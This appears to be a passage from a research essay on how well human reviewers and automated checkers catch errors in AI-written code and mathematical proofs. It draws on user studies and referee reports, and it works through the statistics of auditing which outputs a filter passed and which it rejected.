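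| Instructions | Developers | Found the password leak | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

According to the paper's summary, the instruction made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The share who noticed MD5 roughly tripled. That is still a large effect for one sentence of instruction, so much of the original failure came from limited effort. The checklists made no significant further difference, but a few developers ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing, so this was a weak test of how much a checklist helps people who use it.

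Developers who spent longer on the review were more likely to find the password leak, but time spent was not significantly linked to finding MD5. This is consistent with the idea that extra effort helps reviewers find the leak but doesn't make up for not knowing about MD5. Anyone who follows the error-handling code can see the password going into the log, but MD5 looks fine to someone who hasn't heard that it is broken. One developer who missed it had thought it was a good choice. The evidence is only suggestive, because the developers chose how long to spend.

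Which errors needed a specialist also changed during the experiment. One participant didn't know how strong MD5 was and found out in about a minute by searching online. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both vulnerabilities.

### Reviewing AI-written proofs

Neither experiment used AI-written code. The closest large study of AI outputs is *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), in which 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs, mostly of school-level competition problems. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for it.

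Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which suggests that people with this training could catch these errors with more effort. If each judge is wrong independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which equals 0.904 when p is about 5%.

The miss rate for faulty proofs is probably higher. About 57% of the proofs were faulty, so if every disagreement came from one judge missing a fault, a single judge missed about 9% of the faulty proofs. Both estimates would be too low if some errors are hard for everyone, because two judges who miss the same error agree.

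After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving the judges an AI-written summary that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. The test requires this kind of pointer. The judges said the summary made them faster and better at finding errors, but the researchers did not compare how well they found errors with and without it.

Sometimes reviewers miss a fault because they never open the file that contains it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) asked 45 scientists to assess human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code. One scientist commented on a fault that appeared to undermine a paper's core data, saying that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

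For AI models too, the right instruction may help more than extra time. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review their own code recognised the vulnerability in 70 of 89 programs. Wu and colleagues found in LSCBench that taking more turns did not make the models' code more secure.

### What research mathematicians found

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten research problems with unpublished solutions. At least two expert referees read each of the systems' 39 solutions. Less qualified readers did not take part, so the project can't show what they would have missed. But the referees' reports describe the faults in enough detail to suggest who could have found them.

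One solution concerned an equation with random noise. Its argument needed a property to hold at every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only at almost every starting point. All three referees recommended rejection, and the organisers thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

A solution to a geometry problem deduced its answer from a theorem that does not appear in the real paper it cited. A careful reader could have found this error by looking up the cited proposition.

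Another attempt at the same problem relied on two false inequalities. Scaling all the lengths by c multiplies one side by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so the two sides have different dimensions. A unit checker could have caught this if someone had labelled the quantities with units.

The referees often complained that the solutions explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. Extra time is less useful to a general reader in these cases, because they may spend it checking routine steps that are all correct. It takes experience to notice when the phrase "standard arguments" has replaced the entire difficult part of a solution.

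These solutions would suit a proper version of the test because experts have already located the errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) compiled 24 distinct errors from the referees' reports on 16 of the proofs. Researchers could ask mathematicians from other fields to look for these errors, first without help and then with the relevant page marked.

A wrong proof that takes days to refute is worse for specialists than no proof. The scoring for First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, reflected this. According to *From Solvers to Research*, a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an acknowledged partial result scored zero for correctness.

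### Who can find which errors

The table sorts the main residual errors by who can find them. The last column shows how far each entry rests on judgement.

| Residual error | Who can find it | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known kind of vulnerability | Many developers, once someone asks them to look; a security engineer for the rest | Braz and colleagues' experiment with and without a security instruction | Measured, on code written by people |
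| Wrong theorem | Someone who knows both the mathematics and the formal language | Lee and colleagues needed two mathematically trained readers for each statement | Judgement that others would fail |
| Unstated security policy | Someone who knows who will use the program and what it must keep secret | AI models almost never followed such rules in tests by Wu and colleagues | Judgement, because the tests involved no human readers |
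| Wrong physical model | A physicist or engineer who knows the situation | The missing discharge coefficient and similar cases | Judgement |
| Misread source | A careful reader with the source open; a specialist if the difference is technical | The invented theorem and the "almost every" error that Abouzaid and colleagues describe | Partly judgement |
| Poor code quality | The project's maintainers | METR's maintainers rejected working patches for this reason | Observed for maintainers; judgement that others would miss it |

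Only the entry on well-known vulnerabilities rests on an experiment that varied the help readers received.

Lee and colleagues found that checking for a wrong theorem required a complete understanding of the subject and sustained attention, even in standard graduate algebra. A wrong theorem is also a serious fault, however good the proof. Two Lean experts who wrote a seven-point marking scheme for *ProofLoom* (2026), a system that formalizes optimization research, allowed at most three points for a formalization that reaches the wrong conclusion.

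When a program's security policy is unstated, the program's owner may be a better person to consult than a security specialist. The owner can often say which files users may read, while an outside security engineer would have to ask. The engineer is more useful for working out how an attacker could get around that rule. A grader could save specialist time by having the owner write down such rules first.

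Judging code quality also requires knowledge of the project. An excellent programmer who has never seen the project may not know that a patch ignores its conventions.

### Do checkers remove mostly effort-limited errors?

The hypothesis fits citation lookups, unit checks and recalculated statistics well, since a patient reader could do the same work by hand. It also fits many of the faults that test suites catch, though spotting some of those requires knowledge of the project.

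Proof assistants are the main exception, because they can catch errors that would otherwise need a specialist. If someone had formalized the solution to the equation with random noise, Lean's kernel would have rejected the step from "almost every starting point" to "every starting point", an error the organizers expected a non-expert to struggle to find. Formalization has also exposed gaps in an algebra paper that several AI reviews, and presumably the paper's author, had missed.

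Many of the errors left after checking may not need a specialist. A patient programmer could find the fault in the list-reversal function that passes its tests but fails when both arguments are the same list. A reader can catch a quotation cited to the wrong page by looking at that page. Abouzaid and colleagues report many citation failures even though the academic teams' systems tried to check their citations, and a reader could have found some of these failures by opening the source.

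Other citation faults took more knowledge to spot. Several solutions to one problem closely followed a recent paper without properly crediting it. One referee who objected was apparently the paper's author.

A checker is more likely to catch an error if someone has stated the broken requirement in a form it can read. How difficult the error is for a person matters less. Lean's kernel contains the rules of logic, so it can catch a gap in a proof that most mathematicians would miss. But nobody had included the case where the two lists are the same in the tests for the list-reversal function. This explanation fits the cases here, but testing it would require counting the removed and remaining errors of each kind.

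### How a filter may change its readers

People may read less carefully if they know an output has passed a check. Some developers in the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues relied on checks that they only imagined. One who missed the use of MD5 assumed there would be "some separate security assessment", and another thought someone could change the algorithm elsewhere in the software. All the developers were told to assume that the tests passed, so the experiment can't show whether that instruction made them less careful.

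Studies of AI-written code suggest that people trust it too readily. In two small user studies in *Beware EviLLM* (2026), 17 of 21 participants passed along vulnerabilities that researchers had made an AI system insert. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites Ji and colleagues' finding that developers skip critical review and rate AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary. These findings concern trust in AI-written code generally, not how passing an automated check affects that trust.

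Dekoninck and colleagues checked for a related effect: whether their judges had started to defer to o4-mini, the model that wrote the summaries of possible gaps. The judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's about as often before the summaries were introduced as afterwards, so there was no sign of deference. This is mildly reassuring about warnings, but a "passed" mark could have a different effect because it gives readers a reason to stop looking. A direct experiment would show the mark to a random half of the readers and hide it from the rest.

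Filtering also makes faults rarer, and people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a proof takes far longer than scanning an image, so the size of the effect may be quite different for people grading AI outputs.

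*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. Mathematicians couldn't tell at a glance which one was faulty, so they would have to treat every paper with equal suspicion. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but if Wolfe's result carries over to proofs, few readers would stay equally suspicious after dozens of correct papers.

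A good filter is still worth having. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs are faulty and readers miss 7% of the faults, or 28. A filter that catches 90% of the faulty outputs leaves 40, and even if readers then miss 30% of those, only 12 get through. More faults get through with the filter than without it only if r × m₁ is greater than m₀, where r is the share of faults the filter leaves, and m₀ and m₁ are readers' miss rates without and with the filter. With miss rates of 7% and 30%, the filter has to catch at least 77% of the faults to avoid making things worse. A weaker filter would leave more faults for readers to find, but readers who trusted it too much could become just as careless.

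Graders can counter both effects by adding some outputs with known faults to the queue. This makes faults less rare and shows how many the readers miss. Someone must keep a list of the planted outputs and remove them before anyone uses them.

### How to keep measuring the filter

To find out how many mistakes a checker misses, people have to examine outputs that it passed. Many studies examine only what the checker flagged. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts reviewed 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers, and confirmed 263 of them (83%). That figure measures how often the flags were right. A checker could reach it whether it caught nearly every mistake or only one in ten. *To Err Is Human* acknowledges that the true number of mistakes could be higher.

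A sound audit sends random samples of both passed and rejected outputs to specialists. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes such an audit of an AI judge that had compared AI-written proofs with human ones. Two experts reviewed all 29 proofs the judge had flagged as wrong and confirmed 26 of the errors. They also checked a random 18 of the 371 proofs the judge had classified as taking a different route from the human version.

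Suppose a checker flags 100 of 1,000 outputs, and specialists find that 83 of the flagged outputs are faulty. They also read a random sample of 90 of the 900 passed outputs and find three faulty ones. The sample is a tenth of the passed outputs, so the checker missed an estimated 30 faulty outputs. It caught about 83 of 113, or 73%. If the specialists had read only the flagged outputs, they would have counted 83 faulty outputs in total.

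The estimate is rough because it comes from three faults in a sample of 90. The true fault rate among passed outputs could plausibly be between 0.7% and 9.4%, so the checker may have caught as few as half of the faulty outputs or as many as 93%.

Pooling the two samples would also be wrong. The specialists found 86 faults in 190 outputs, or 45%, but the estimated rate for all 1,000 outputs is 11.3%. The pooled figure is too high because the specialists read every flagged output but only a tenth of the others.

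An audit that finds no faults does not show that there are none. If a share p of passed outputs is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual upper limit for p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If specialists read 100 outputs and find no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 3%. At any higher rate, a sample of 100 would have no faults less than 5% of the time. If they read only 18 and find no faults, the rate could be as high as about 15%. To lower the limit to 1%, they would have to read about 300 outputs without finding a fault, which would take 150 hours at half an hour each.

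The calculation assumes that specialists see every fault in what they read. If they find only a share s, the limit rises to about 3/(s × n). With 100 outputs, the limit is 3.3% if readers find 91% of faults, as the judges of competition proofs may have done, and 6.5% if they find 46%, as the developers looking for the password leak did. Planted faults can be used to estimate s if they are about as hard to find as the real ones.

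Specialists also make mistakes. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no confirmed substantive errors outstanding in the ten results OpenAI released in August, but it had to correct one of its own reviewers' assessments. A second specialist should independently read some of the sample. Neither reader should know whether the checker passed an output, because that could influence their judgement.

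An AI grader can help with the audit but shouldn't replace the specialists. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested an automatic proof grader whose average scores for 14 models correlated closely with those of human experts, but still recommends human verification of individual results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) shows why, with a mistake that adding a second AI grader would not have revealed. Two separate model-based evaluations gave credit to a system's proofs for two Olympiad problems, but the official graders gave each proof only one point out of seven.

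The sample of rejected outputs shows how much good work the filter wrongly rejects. This matters most when nobody else reads the rejected outputs. Both samples need to be redrawn whenever the AI system, the checker or the type of task changes, because a limit calculated for earlier outputs may not apply to new ones.

The audit can also show which faults need a specialist. When specialists find a fault in an output that passed the checker, the grader can give that output to several less qualified readers, first without help, then with a general warning, and finally with the relevant passage marked. If most of them find the fault after the warning, the grader can assign similar checks to less qualified readers and give them the same warning.
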